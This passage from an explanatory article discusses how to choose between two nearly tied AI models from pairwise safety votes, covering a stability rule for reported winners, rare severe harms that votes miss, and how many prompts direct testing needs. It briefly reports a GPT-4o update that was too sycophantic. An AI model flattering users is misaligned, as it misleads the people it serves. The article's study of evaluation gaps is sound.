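For 2,000 comparisons and a tolerance of 1%, the rule reports A alone if A comes first at least 11 percentage points more often than B. The required gap rises to 56 points with 10,000 subsets. A comes first in about 97% of the subsets, so it easily passes, even though deleting 21 chosen comparisons would put B ahead.

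Sharing one model is a weak form of agreement, and Soloff and colleagues call it a minimal notion of stability. The guarantee also doesn't mean that the set contains the safest model. Adrian and colleagues contrast their rule with methods that aim to include the best model with high probability, which require assumptions about how the data arose.

The sets need not be much longer than an ordinary list. Liang and colleagues extended the rule to the top k items and to full rankings, and tested the top-k version on Netflix film ratings. They drew 100 random samples of 1,000 users and listed the top 20 films for each. In the worst sample, 85% of single-user deletions changed the ordinary top 20. With the extended rule, the lists averaged 21.2 films, and in every sample, at most 3.8% of deletions left fewer than 20 films in common between the lists before and after the deletion.

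### What a wrong choice costs

When two models are nearly tied, choosing the wrong one makes little difference on the measure the judges used. Suppose 5% of comparisons are decisive and B, which is actually safer, would win 51% of them. A developer who releases A then gets the less safe answer, on balance, for one prompt in 1,000 (0.05 × 0.02). Finding out which model is ahead may not be worth a delay. A's lead of 20 votes is also a weak reason to reject B if B is cheaper or better understood.

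This argument fails if the models differ in rare, severe harms. Suppose A gives usable instructions for a deadly weapon on one prompt in 10,000, and B on one in 100,000. There is an 82% chance that A never gives such an answer in 2,000 comparisons, and if it does, B will probably gain only one vote. Over 10 million similar prompts, A would give about 1,000 such answers and B about 100. Neither a confidence interval for the votes nor a removal test would be likely to reveal this difference.

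Models that do better on mild harms don't always do better on severe ones, which makes the votes less useful here. OpenAI's o1 won the safety votes against GPT-4o, but its failures tended to be more severe.

OpenAI described a related problem in 2025, after releasing an update to GPT-4o that was too sycophantic. The small number of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy. The users were expressing preferences, not judging safety, but collecting more such preferences would probably have strengthened the case for release.

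A developer with two nearly tied models should therefore test directly for the severe failures before collecting more votes. To be 95% confident that a model fails on fewer than one relevant prompt in 10,000, the developer needs to run about 30,000 such prompts without a failure. Red teamers may find failures with far fewer prompts, but their success rate doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter them. If neither kind of test shows a difference between the models, the developer can reasonably choose by votes, price or speed.
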